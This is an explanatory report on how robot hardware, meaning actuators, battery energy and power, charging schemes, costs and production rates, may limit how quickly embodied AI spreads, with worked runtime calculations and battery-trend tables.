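# Batteries, actuators and robot costs as limits on embodied AI timelines

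## What does it mean to say that hardware could slow embodied AI?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a vehicle, a drone or a humanoid (a robot with a torso, two arms and usually two legs). Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place it in the overlap between conventional factory robots, which have little judgment and repeat motions that an engineer programmed in advance, and chatbots, which have judgment but no body. They admit that the name is partly a marketing device to set recent work apart from ordinary robotics. Some companies prefer "physical AI", which VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats as a closely related term with a slightly wider meaning.

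Hardware here means the robot's body: the frame, the units that move it, the power supply, the onboard computers and the sensors. VerWey finds these five systems in robots of every type, though in very different proportions.

Fixed robot arms in factories draw power from a cable and use six or seven motors to weld or lift. Wheeled robots range from robot vacuum cleaners to the carts that carry goods around warehouses. Other types include flying drones and quadrupeds, four-legged robots that mostly inspect and patrol sites. Humanoids have 20 to 30 motors or more and are still rare. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers built roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025, compared with about 570,000 arms.

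The debate about hardware nevertheless centres on humanoids and on mobile robots with arms, because people hope to use them for many jobs. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) gives the usual reason in its position paper on humanoids, which is that people have fitted their surroundings to the human body, so a general-purpose machine with a similar build could have an advantage there. It could use the same doors, shelves and tools without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Humanoids also combine the engineering problems, since they carry their own battery, hold themselves upright and need some kind of hand. People disagree about whether the human shape is worth that trouble. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects many robots to look nothing like people, with tools mounted directly on an arm.

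### The forecasting question

If AI became as good as people at every thinking task tomorrow, how long would it be before machines did a large share of the world's physical work?

The first half of that supposition no longer sounds far-fetched. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, points out that AI systems now produce original proofs on long-open mathematical problems, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Robots look less impressive. In February 2026 VerWey described humanoids that could finish a half marathon but struggled to navigate a street on their own and could not do tasks that require dexterity.

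In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate a demanding milestone for embodied AI, the point at which AI systems with their own robots, mines and chip factories could keep going and growing if every human vanished. Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. They disagree partly about how inventive very capable AI would be, but much of the gap concerns robots. Cotra asks whether today's humanoids do so little useful work because they have "bad bodies" or "bad brains", and leans towards brains. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable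 robots.

Knowing whether hardware could slow embodied AI requires separating hardware limits from limits of software and training data. The cleanest test is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely in place of its software. In 2024, Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, served drinks as a bartender. According to Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, the hardware was capable of the job but the software was not, so Tesla apparently had people control the robots remotely. If a teleoperated robot succeeds at a task, its hardware is good enough for that task. Failure is weaker evidence that the hardware is inadequate, because the remote controls may be clumsy even when the robot's body is capable.

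The shortage of training data for robots is a separate limit. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls it the "100,000-year data gap" in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). He told the trade publication The Robot Report that a person would need about 100,000 years to read all the text on the internet, the kind of material language models learn from, and that nothing close to that amount of data exists for robots. Gill Pratt, who heads the Toyota Research Institute, also points to data and reasoning as obstacles in the institute's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*. Neither is a problem with motors or batteries. The forecasting question assumes an AI that learns a new manual job as quickly as a human apprentice. Such an AI would not need 100,000 years of examples, so the data shortage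 is mostly outside the question.

Hardware limits and software limits are sometimes hard to separate. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the touch sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels, so nobody can collect that data. On this view, a hardware problem causes the data shortage. Weak AI may also hold back hardware. Binder argues that general-purpose machinery becomes worth building only once AI can control it, which would mean that some of today's hardware is poor because there has been little reason to improve it.

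Separating bodies from software matters to a forecast because the two improve at different speeds. VerWey writes that batteries, motors, sensors and actuators change far more slowly than algorithms. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and guess that robot technology takes one to four years to do the same.

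### Three kinds of limit

Hardware can slow embodied AI by limiting what one robot can do, making its work too expensive, or limiting how many robots exist.

The limit on ability comes from physics. If an arm's joints cannot hold 20 kilograms, no software will make them hold it. Jonathan Hurst, an engineer at the robot maker Agility Robotics, describes AI as "software trapped behind the physics of the hardware" in *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware*, first published in *Science Robotics* in August 2026. Industrial robots already follow an exact path better than people do, which makes them better at spot welding and machining metal. People remain much better at crossing rough ground, at assembly, and at anything where the body has to give way a little on contact. Hurst puts this down to friction, inertia and springiness in the joints, which shape how a limb responds to something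 unexpected, such as a step down. Hurst holds a stake in Agility, which gives him a commercial reason to stress hardware, but it is still true that software can act on the world only through the joints it has. How much work this rules out is less clear. Binder replies that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch.

A robot may be able to do a job and still cost more than the person who does it now. Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, argues that cost, not intelligence, is the real barrier in factories today. That cost depends on how long the robot lasts as well as its purchase price. A $30,000 robot that wears out after 1,000 working hours costs $30 an hour before electricity and repairs, but only $3 an hour if it lasts 10,000 hours. *Renaissance of hardware*, from the German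 research institute Fraunhofer IPA, reports that the actuators, gears, batteries and sensors for humanoids only partly meet industrial requirements for robustness, service life and cost.

Lee's favourite example is a sidewalk delivery robot, which is much simpler than a humanoid. Six years before the debate with Cotra, Lee watched robots from the company Starship deliver lunch at George Mason University. They were boxes on wheels that drove four miles an hour, and they worked. Lee wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but suspects repairs, human upkeep and thin margins. This is only one anecdote, but it is useful because the robots needed no hardware breakthrough.

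Hardware would still limit the number of robots even if they were capable and cheap. A company can copy software almost instantly, but each robot needs parts, a factory and workers to assemble it. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with unlimited funding, a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. A shortage of a single component can also limit the whole industry's output, however many factories there are.

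These limits affect one another. Mass production lowers the cost of each robot, so a shortage of robots also keeps them expensive. Reliability affects how many robots are needed. Lee remarks that if a thousand humanoids were enough, an AI could tolerate robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them, but that this would be unworkable with tens of millions.

A hardware limit can also postpone a forecast date, slow growth, or only raise costs. Suppose, for illustration, that manufacturers build 10,000 robots a year and the economy could use 10 million. Reaching that level requires a thousandfold increase in output, or about ten doublings, which would take five years if output doubled every six months. A one-year wait for the first new factories would extend that to six years, while a parts shortage that stretched each doubling to twelve months would extend it to ten.

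Higher hardware costs may not delay embodied AI at all. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy that reinvests what it makes, robots and chips are such a small part of total output that making them ten times more expensive barely changes the growth rate. Edwards treats price as the whole problem, but is describing a different situation, in which a factory manager compares a humanoid with a worker at today's prices. A high price could therefore delay the start of a build-out and matter little once it is under way. The claim that "hardware will slow embodied AI" is incomplete unless it specifies which limit is meant, and whether that limit delays the start, slows the pace or only raises the cost.

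### Motors, gears and batteries

Torque is turning force, measured in newton-metres (N·m). Holding a one-kilogram bottle of water at arm's length, about 60 centimetres from the shoulder, takes roughly 6 N·m at the shoulder, plus the torque needed to hold up the arm itself. Bending the elbow to bring the bottle 30 centimetres from the shoulder halves the torque needed for the bottle. This is why a robot can carry a box against its chest more easily than it can put the same box on a far shelf.

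Mechanical power is torque multiplied by the speed of rotation. A gear adds no power, so it can only increase one by reducing the other, and it loses a little power to friction. When a cyclist shifts to a low gear on a steep hill, the pedals turn more times for each turn of the wheel, and the wheel pushes harder.

Electric motors spin fast with little torque, but a knee or a shoulder needs slow, strong movement. A precision gear called a reducer converts one into the other. The reducer, the motor, a position sensor and the electronics that control the current together make up an actuator, the unit that moves a joint. A cordless drill has most of these parts, including a motor, a gearbox and a trigger that sets the current. Adding a sensor to measure the angle of the chuck would make it a crude robot joint.

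*AGILOped* (2025) describes an open-source humanoid for research that uses ten identical actuators at $545 each. The motor in each actuator turns 36 times for every turn of the joint, and a sensor on the motor's shaft divides each motor turn into 65,536 steps. The joint's peak torque is 40 N·m, so the motor has to produce only a little over 1 N·m, ignoring friction. The rated torque, the level for sustained work, is 18 N·m. A rival unit of similar weight spins faster, but it reaches only 80% of the peak torque and costs about twice as much.

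Hurst expects motors to get stronger but thinks that robots, especially large ones, will always need a transmission, because big machines are weaker for their size than small ones. Doubling every dimension of a robot makes its limbs eight times as heavy and its levers twice as long, so its joints need roughly sixteen times the torque, but a motor doubled in every dimension produces only about eight times as much. According to *Task-Oriented Co-Design and Optimization of Geared Actuators for Robotic Applications* (2026), the motor's shape, the gear ratio, the mass and the control limits together determine which combinations of torque and speed a joint can reach. Designers therefore can't choose the gear on its own, and a joint that suits a slow lift may work poorly for a jump.

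Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over time, measured in watt-hours. *Measuring electricity*, an explainer from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. By VerWey's figures, a humanoid typically carries a battery of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours. A 2-kilowatt-hour battery would light that bulb for 50 hours, but a robot drawing 1,000 watts would empty it in two.

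The weight of that battery depends on whether one counts only the cells or the whole pack. A cordless drill's battery is a pack containing several cells, the sealed units that store the energy, plus wiring, protective electronics and a plastic case, which add weight but store no energy. If cells hold 250 watt-hours per kilogram and make up three-quarters of the pack's weight, the pack holds about 190 per kilogram. Battery makers often advertise the figure for the cell, which understates the weight a walking robot has to carry.

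## How long can a robot work on one battery?

Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to *Humanoid Robots Near Commercialization as Solid-State Batteries Advance* (2026), a summary by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. It puts their battery packs generally under 2 kilowatt-hours. VerWey gives a higher figure of 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, while Zhu and Wang (2026) say in *Humanoid Robots and Lithium-ion Batteries* that two-legged humanoids generally carry less than 1. The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different robots, since the field includes child-sized research machines as well as full-sized factory ones.

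A robot that runs for two to four hours on a 2-kilowatt-hour pack draws 500 to 1,000 watts on average. A robot that runs as long on a smaller pack must draw less.

Reported battery life varies widely between robots. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* gives a runtime of five hours for the Figure 03 humanoid, which has a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery. Boston Dynamics (2026) lists four hours for its 90-kilogram Atlas, or two with heavy lifting. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Launches Digit 5*, reports 90 minutes for the 129-kilogram Digit 5.

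| Robot | Pack | Running time | Average draw | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | 2.3 kWh | 5 h | 460 W | Figure |
| Tesla Optimus Gen 2 | 2.3 kWh | about 2 h, moving | about 1,150 W | TrendForce |
| Unitree H1 | 0.864 kWh | under 4 h, standing still | over 216 W | TrendForce |
| Atlas | not stated | 4 h, or 2 h with heavy lifting | unknown | Boston Dynamics |
| Digit 5 | not stated | 1.5 h | unknown | Koetsier |

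Figure 03 lasts two and a half times as long as Optimus Gen 2, although both carry the same amount of energy. Figure says its robot runs for five hours "at peak performance" but does not explain what that means. A running time means little without the task, and a maker can largely determine the number by choosing what the robot does during the test.

A working humanoid draws roughly one to three times as much power as an adult doing steady manual work, who burns about 300 to 400 watts of food energy. People have a far larger advantage in energy storage, because a kilogram of body fat holds about 9,000 watt-hours, some 45 times as much as a kilogram of good battery pack. Muscle wastes around three-quarters of that energy as heat, more than motors do, but the remaining gap is still large enough that a worker can skip lunch and finish the shift.

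### Where the power goes

The cleanest measurements come from *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a humanoid 1.3 metres tall and weighing 30.7 kilograms, with a wheel lying flat in each foot. The ankle can tip the wheel upright, so the robot can walk or roll using the same battery and computer. The researchers measured the voltage and current at the battery while the robot stood still for five minutes, and then while it travelled back and forth along an 8-metre track.

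Standing still took 74 watts. The joints produced less than half a watt of mechanical power, so almost all of the power went to the onboard computer, the communications, the electronics that drive the motors and any current the motors needed to hold the pose. Walking raised the total to between 128 and 173 watts. Rolling took 94 to 111 watts with straight knees and 111 to 123 watts with bent knees, because bent legs need motor torque to hold the body up.

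These totals understate the advantage of wheels because the wheels kept up with the commanded speeds of 0.4, 0.6 and 1 metre per second, but the legs did not. At the highest setting, the energy and power figures imply that the walking robot moved at about 0.34 metres per second and the rolling one at about 1.1. Over the same distance, walking used two to five times as much energy as rolling with straight knees.

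Robots can use a large share of their power for things other than movement. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists a 564-watt-hour battery for Spot, a four-legged inspection robot that weighs 33.8 kilograms. Spot typically runs for about 90 minutes, which implies an average draw of 376 watts. With the motors off, it lasts 180 minutes, which implies 188 watts. About half of its energy goes to computers, sensors and radios, so even if its legs used no energy, Spot would run only twice as long. Unitree's H1 draws more than 216 watts standing still, though some of that holds the robot up.

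Atlas's battery lasts half as long when the robot does heavy lifting, so its average power draw must double. Very little of the extra power can go into raising the load, because lifting 30 kilograms by a metre six times a minute takes only 29 watts. The rest goes into moving the robot's own arms and torso, and into heat, since an electric joint draws current even while it holds a load still.

Onboard computing could use more power in future robots. *The Humanoid Robot Bottleneck Is the Battery* (2026), an unsigned article on the website Technologies.org, argues that better AI makes the battery problem worse, because larger models draw power whether or not the robot is moving. The article is right about the direction of the effect but gives no wattage, and the size of the effect depends on how much power the rest of the robot draws.

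### A formula for running time

The useful quantity for movement is the cost of transport, which is the energy a machine uses to move divided by its weight times the distance. It has no units, so it allows a fair comparison between robots of different sizes. Running time then follows from a short formula:

running time = usable pack energy ÷ (fixed power + cost of transport × total weight × speed)

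Fixed power is the power the robot draws when it is not travelling. Weight is a force in newtons, equal to the mass in kilograms times 9.81.

A hypothetical robot weighs 60 kilograms without its battery, draws 200 watts of fixed power and walks at 1 metre per second with a cost of transport of 0.5. Its 10-kilogram pack stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram, of which it can use 90%, leaving a reserve to protect the cells, so the usable energy is 1,800 watt-hours. With the pack, the robot weighs 70 kilograms, or 687 newtons, so walking takes 0.5 × 687 × 1, or about 343 watts. Adding the fixed power gives 543 watts, so the pack lasts 3.3 hours, which is within TrendForce's range.

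A 20-kilogram pack doubles the usable energy to 3,600 watt-hours. The heavier robot needs 392 watts to walk and 592 watts in total, so it lasts 6.1 hours. Carrying the extra 10 kilograms takes only 49 watts.

The value of 0.5 is slightly optimistic for legs. Ning and colleagues report 1.0 to 1.7 for walking, but their figures include all the energy drawn from the battery, including what the electronics use. Subtracting the 74 watts that X2-N draws while standing still leaves roughly 0.4 to 1.0 for walking and 0.11 to 0.15 for rolling with straight knees. The next table shows the same calculation for less efficient legs and for wheels, with everything else unchanged.

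| Pack | Legs, cost of transport 0.5 | Legs, cost of transport 1.0 | Wheels, cost of transport 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 3.3 h | 2.0 h | 6.4 h |
| 20 kg | 6.1 h | 3.7 h | 12.2 h |
| 30 kg | 8.4 h | 5.0 h | 17.7 h |

The figures in the wheeled column are consistent with robots on the market. Zhu and Wang write that wheeled humanoids typically carry more than 1.5 kilowatt-hours and run for more than six hours, partly because moving on wheels takes less energy and there is more room for the battery. A wheeled base often adds weight, which would shorten these runtimes somewhat.

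A larger AI model that needed 100 more watts for computing would cut the walking robot's 3.3 hours to 2.8, and the wheeled robot's 6.4 hours to 4.7. The computer's power use matters more when the robot's body is more efficient. A robot in a factory could send some of that computing to a server wirelessly, but it might stop if the connection dropped.

Battery life also depends on how much the robot moves. With the 10-kilogram pack, a robot lasts 4.8 hours if it walks half the time and stands the rest, and nine hours if it only stands. Many jobs are mostly standing, but they also involve lifting and reaching, which the formula leaves out.

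The Technologies.org article makes the stronger claim that the returns from a bigger battery soon "go flat and then negative", because the added weight requires more torque at the hips and knees, which uses some of the extra energy. The formula gives no such turning point. For the second 10 kilograms of battery to add no running time, they would have to double the robot's total draw, from 543 to 1,086 watts, and they raise it by less than a tenth. The cost of transport may indeed rise with weight, because heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque. But even if all of the walking power grew with the square of the robot's weight, which overstates the effect, the 20-kilogram pack would still last 5.6 hours.

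### What keeps batteries small

If a heavier pack costs so little energy, the obvious question is why makers don't fit one.

One reason is that increasing a robot's weight from 70 to 80 kilograms raises the load on every leg joint by a seventh. The motors and gears must withstand peak loads, such as during a stumble, as well as average ones. Extra battery weight can also reduce how much cargo the robot can carry. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Digit 5 can carry about 50 pounds, or 23 kilograms. If its legs set that limit, another 10 kilograms of battery would use up more than 40% of it. A manufacturer could fit stronger joints, but they would be heavier and more expensive.

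Space is also limited, because the battery usually shares the torso with the computers and the motors for the waist and shoulders. Figure's first humanoid carried its battery in an external backpack. By the third generation, the company had raised the pack's energy density by 94% and moved it inside the torso, where its steel and aluminium case also serves as part of the robot's frame. This saves weight elsewhere in the body but makes the battery harder to enlarge without redesigning the torso.

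A lithium-ion cell that overheats can start a self-sustaining reaction, called thermal runaway, that spreads to neighbouring cells. Figure requires that no flame escape its battery pack if one cell fails this way. It puts an insulating compound between the cells, fits a vent that stops flames, and tests the design by deliberately overheating a cell. The case must also survive a one-metre drop onto concrete from any angle. These protections add weight, and a larger pack has a larger potential fire to contain. LG Energy Solution, which makes cells for robots, ranks safety above every other requirement because humanoids are meant to work near people.

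None of these rules out a somewhat larger battery, and Zhu and Wang suggest that makers have had more urgent problems. Running for longer doesn't help if a robot can't do its job reliably. Joints, body shapes and computers are also changing so fast that a custom battery might not fit next year's model. Zhu and Wang add that most of the talk about humanoids and batteries comes from battery vendors. That is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of LG's statement that longer running time is essential for practical deployment, although LG is right that industrial shifts last 8 to 12 hours.

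### Charging, swapping and spare robots

Agility has shortened the runtime of its Digit robot but made charging faster. An earlier Digit could run for up to four hours, according to The Robot Report, while Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine minutes. According to the Chinese report *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (IT之家, 2026), Digit 5 works for ten minutes per minute of charging, compared with two for Digit 4, and its battery pack is smaller and lighter. Agility aims for the robot to work more than 20 hours a day.

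The effect on the number of robots is easy to work out. A robot that runs for some time and then charges is available for only part of each cycle, so keeping one post filled around the clock takes more than one robot on average. The fleet multiplier is

1 + charging time ÷ running time

Keeping one Digit 4 at work at all times takes 1 + 1/2, or 1.5, robots, and keeping one Digit 5 at work takes 1.1. A warehouse that needs 100 robots working at all times would therefore have to buy 150 Digit 4s or 110 Digit 5s, before allowing for repairs. Figure 03 charges at 2 kilowatts, so filling its pack takes at least 70 minutes, and the ratio is about 1.23. For Atlas, the ratio would be 1.375 if it waited for its 90-minute charge, and 1.75 with heavy lifting.

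The Technologies.org article says that covering a single post across two shifts would take three or four robots if each works for two hours and then charges for one. That schedule requires only 1.5 robots per post, which a small site would have to round up to two. Two robots could take turns with time to spare. The article is right that a manager who compares one robot's price with one worker's wage will get the wrong answer.

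Replacing 90 minutes' worth of energy in nine minutes means charging at ten times the robot's average power draw. If Digit 5 uses about 1,000 watts, which is a guess because Agility has not published the battery's capacity, each charger must supply 10 kilowatts, five times as much as Figure's. Working 20 hours a day would also require about 13 charges a day, or almost 5,000 a year. Agility and its battery supplier, Nyobolt, promise a long cycle life but have given no figure. The robot reaches its first trial customers in the first half of 2027, so nobody has shown that it can keep up that schedule in a working warehouse.

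Swapping the battery avoids the wait for charging. Atlas walks to a station and changes its own pack in about three minutes. The Walker S2, from the Chinese maker UBTECH, is also built to change its own pack, and Apptronik's Apollo can take a new one without restarting. With swapping, the multiplier applies to packs instead of robots. An Atlas pack that lasts four hours and takes an hour and a half to charge needs 0.375 spares per robot, or about 38 for a fleet of 100 and 75 if the robots do heavy lifting. Spare packs are much cheaper than spare robots, though the stations and safe storage add to the cost.

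A robot that stays at a single bench could run from a mains cable, as factory arms do, and would barely need a battery. Figure 03 has charging coils in its feet, which Figure says let it step onto a wireless stand and charge at 2 kilowatts. A robot that draws 460 watts on average could keep its battery charged by spending about a quarter of its time on such a stand. Work often has gaps that would allow this. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) describes a Digit at a Schaeffler plant in South Carolina that loads machine parts into an industrial washer. The robot can deliver parts faster than the washer can clean them, so it has time to charge without reducing output.

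### When a short running time rules out a job

A short running time mostly adds cost when a robot works in a building with power. Ticong reports that some customers want one robot to cover three shifts, which is more than one person covers. Even Digit 5's target falls slightly short of that, but a second robot or a spare battery pack would make up the difference.

The extra robots would delay a large build-out only slightly. If output doubled every six months, building 1.5 times as many robots would take about three and a half months longer, because a 1.5-fold increase is a little over half a doubling. Building 1.1 times as many would add less than a month. Running time alone would not make the delay longer, but a shortage of batteries or chargers could.

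Battery life limits a robot more when it works away from a power supply. The 60-kilogram robot with a 10-kilogram pack can walk about 12 kilometres on one charge, so it can go 6 kilometres from its charger and return if it does no work on the way. A generator or a van full of charged packs would be enough for most farms and building sites. Steep forests, mountain rescue sites and collapsed buildings often have no track for a van, so a robot there must carry all the energy it will use, along with its tools.

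## How fast are batteries improving?

A robot far from a power supply can work longer only if it uses less energy or carries a better battery. Specific energy, the energy a battery stores per kilogram, has risen by 4 to 5% a year since lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991. Battery prices have fallen about three times as fast.

### What sets the energy in a cell

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes, layers of powder that can absorb and release lithium. The negative electrode, or anode, is usually graphite, and the positive electrode, or cathode, is a metal oxide or phosphate. A porous plastic sheet keeps them apart, and a liquid electrolyte lets lithium ions through but blocks electrons. Charging forces lithium out of the cathode and into the graphite. During use, the lithium returns to the cathode because it is more stable there. The ions cross the electrolyte, while the electrons have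 to flow through the robot's motors and computers.

*Trends in Automotive Battery Cell Design* (Link, Neef and Wicke, 2023) calculates a cell's specific energy by multiplying the charge that moves by the voltage, then dividing by the cell's mass. A cylindrical cell of the kind used in some electric cars moves about 5 ampere-hours at 3.6 volts, which is 18 watt-hours. If it weighs 70 grams, its specific energy is about 257 Wh/kg.

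The electrode materials determine most of that figure. Graphite needs six carbon atoms to hold one lithium atom, so the carbon weighs about ten times as much as the lithium. According to Link and colleagues, a kilogram of nickel-rich oxide cathode can supply more than 700 watt-hours when paired with graphite, while a kilogram of lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cathode can supply about 512. LFP is cheaper and tolerates heat better, so many makers use it anyway.

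Those figures leave out the anode. The table adds its weight, using standard values for how much lithium each material holds, to give an upper limit for a cell made only of electrode materials.

| Cathode and anode | Electrode material per kWh | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| LFP and graphite | 2.8 kg | about 360 Wh/kg |
| Nickel-rich oxide and graphite | 2.2 kg | about 460 Wh/kg |
| Nickel-rich oxide and silicon | 1.6 kg | about 610 Wh/kg |
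| Nickel-rich oxide and lithium metal | 1.5 kg | about 685 Wh/kg |

Silicon holds nearly ten times as much lithium as graphite, but it swells to three or four times its volume as it fills, which cracks the electrode. Lithium metal needs no host material, but it tends to grow needles that can pierce the separator and short-circuit the cell. With either anode, the cathode makes up almost all the remaining weight, so a better anode would add little more, and much larger gains would require a different cathode. Lithium-sulphur cells could store at most about 2,500 Wh/kg and lithium-oxygen cells about 3,500, but both have tended to wear out quickly.

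Real cells fall well short of these ceilings. Link and colleagues put the average LFP car cell of 2021 at around 160 Wh/kg and the best types of nickel-rich cell at 250 to 260 Wh/kg. Besides the electrode materials, a cell's weight includes electrolyte, separator, casing and the metal foils that carry current out of the electrodes. A copper foil 9 thousandths of a millimetre thick weighs about a third as much as the graphite coating on it. Makers have been thinning the foils and separators, but copper foil much thinner than 6 thousandths of a millimetre is too weak to handle.

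A battery pack stores less energy per kilogram than its cells do, and the gap is wider for small packs. Halving every dimension of a pack cuts its volume to an eighth but its surface area only to a quarter, so each kilowatt-hour needs twice as much case if the walls stay equally thick. A robot's pack may also need thicker walls to protect the cells when the robot falls.

### Three decades of improvement

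*Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) has the longest careful record, with specifications for 1,716 cells. The specific energy of the 98th-percentile cell rose from about 80 Wh/kg in 1991 to over 250 Wh/kg in 2018, or about 4.3% a year. Link and colleagues found that the average car cell, weighted by sales, improved by about 70% between 2010 and 2021, or 4.9% a year.

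Energy per litre has grown somewhat faster. Link and colleagues found that it doubled in car cells over the same eleven years, or about 6.5% a year. That helps a humanoid whose torso has no room for a bigger pack, but it doesn't reduce the load on its knees.

The best cells on sale now have a specific energy well above the 2018 level. Electronic Design's *This New Lithium Cell Tech May Put SpaceX Out of Business* (2026) reports that Amprius, which makes cells with silicon anodes, has passed 500 Wh/kg in a production cell for drones that stay in the stratosphere. That is a gain of 9% a year from Ziegler and Trancik's 2018 figure of 250 Wh/kg, and 5.4% a year since 1991. But the comparison with 2018 overstates recent progress, because it sets a single specialised cell against a 98th percentile. Ziegler and Trancik decided against using a series of yearly record-holders because it gave individual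 cells too much weight. A solar-powered drone is also easy on its battery, which it discharges slowly once a night.

For a robot with a fixed battery weight, running time grows in proportion to the pack's specific energy. This table shows how long it would take for running time to increase from two hours to four, and to eight, if nothing else about the robot changed.

| Yearly gain | Where the rate comes from | Two hours to four | Two hours to eight |
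|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | Near-best cells, 1991–2018 | 16 years | 33 years |
| 4.9% | Average car cells, 2010–2021 | 14 years | 29 years |
| 5% | Round figure | 14 years | 28 years |
| 8% | Optimistic case | 9 years | 18 years |

The historical record supports an improvement rate of 5% a year, or slightly less. Getting 8% requires either choosing a favourable starting year or assuming that progress over the next decade will be faster than over the last three.

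Even 28 years may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes the trend can continue that far. A robot whose cells store 250 Wh/kg today would need 1,000 Wh/kg for a fourfold gain. The ceiling for nickel-rich oxide with lithium metal is about 685 Wh/kg, and even a weightless case would not close the gap. A twofold gain is much more realistic, since Amprius already sells a cell that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as an ordinary one. Robot makers who want eight hours of runtime will have to get the rest from heavier packs, more efficient bodies or battery swaps.

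The market also adopts the latest cell technology more slowly than industry announcements suggest, according to Link and colleagues. Their example is a cathode with 80% nickel, which was well known by 2021 but had only 8% of that year's market. They lacked data on many Chinese cells, so the true share may have been different. Even so, a 2026 announcement of a cell for 2028 is a poor guide to what robots will carry in 2028.

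### Energy against power

A battery's specific energy limits how long a robot can run, while its specific power limits how hard the robot can push at any moment. Improving one usually reduces the other.

A cell stores more energy if its electrodes are thick and tightly packed, because less of its weight goes into foil and separator. But the lithium ions have to travel further through narrower pores, which raises the cell's internal resistance. Cells for power tools and hybrid cars have thinner, more porous electrodes, which can supply high currents but store less energy. Link and colleagues found that car makers were moving towards dense, high-energy electrodes but had not made the coatings much thicker, even though thicker coatings would raise energy and cut cost. A plausible reason is that thicker coatings charge more slowly, though the data could not confirm this.

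The effect on a robot can be large. A 2-kilowatt-hour pack might use 111 of the 18-watt-hour cells described above, each with a resistance of 25 thousandths of an ohm. At a steady output of 1,000 watts, this pack wastes about 17 watts as heat inside the cells. If the robot stumbles and its legs need 8,000 watts, each cell must supply 24 amperes. Heat grows with the square of the current, so the waste rises to about 1,600 watts. Each cell's voltage also drops from 3.6 to 3.0. A nearly empty cell starts nearer 3.2 volts, and the same burst would lower it below 2.5, where protective electronics often cut the power. The robot would then fall even though the pack still held some energy.

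Cars have less trouble with this because their batteries are so large. The average electric car in Link and colleagues' data carried 54 kilowatt-hours in 2021. If it draws 100 kilowatts to overtake, each kilowatt-hour of battery supplies less than 2 kilowatts, compared with the 4 needed from each kilowatt-hour in the stumbling robot's pack. Cells that suit a car may therefore suit a robot poorly, and cells designed for a drone that flies slowly all night may be worse.

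The same resistance also limits fast charging, when current flows in the other direction. Agility's fast-charging Digit 5 needs cells that accept very high currents, which is probably one reason its running time is short.

Designers can work around this problem by pairing high-energy cells with supercapacitors, which store little energy but release it very quickly. A burst of 8,000 watts lasting half a second takes only about 1.1 watt-hours, less than a thousandth of the pack's capacity. Supercapacitors hold roughly 5 Wh/kg, so a few hundred grams of them could supply the burst while the cells supplied the steady load. The extra electronics would add weight and cost. The trade-off between energy and power makes the battery harder to design, but it doesn't rule out long running times.

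### Solid-state cells

Solid-state cells replace the liquid electrolyte with a solid, such as a ceramic or a sulphide. The solid stores no energy and is usually denser than the liquid, so the change alone does not make a cell lighter. Researchers hope a solid layer will block lithium needles and make lithium-metal anodes practical. It should also reduce the risk of fire. Semi-solid cells keep some liquid, which helps their layers stay in contact.

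The most prominent attempt to use all-solid-state cells in a robot comes from the Chinese car maker XPeng. According to 黄 (2026), in *小鹏机器人固态电池小批量量产*, XPeng announced in 2025 that its IRON robot would be the first humanoid to use them. By September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *消息称小鹏机器人将采用固液电池方案推进量产* (2026), which relays a trade outlet, XPeng had failed to buy all-solid-state cells from BYD, Gotion and CALB and had settled on semi-solid ones from a smaller supplier. The same report quotes the chairman of CATL, the world's largest battery maker, rating the maturity of all-solid-state technology at 4 out of 9.

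XPeng announced in October that it had finished small-scale production of what it still calls a solid-state battery. According to Gasgoo's *XPENG Starts Small-Scale Production of Solid-State Battery for Humanoid Robots* (2026), the company claims that the battery weighs about 30% less than a conventional one, has roughly 30% more capacity, and survives impact and a nail driven through it. If one pack has both advantages over the same conventional battery, it stores about 1.9 times (1.3 ÷ 0.7) as much energy per kilogram, which would be remarkable for semi-solid cells. If the claims describe two alternative designs, the gain is 1.3 to 1.4 times. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right because XPeng's claims include no figure in Wh/kg. They also omit cycle life and price.

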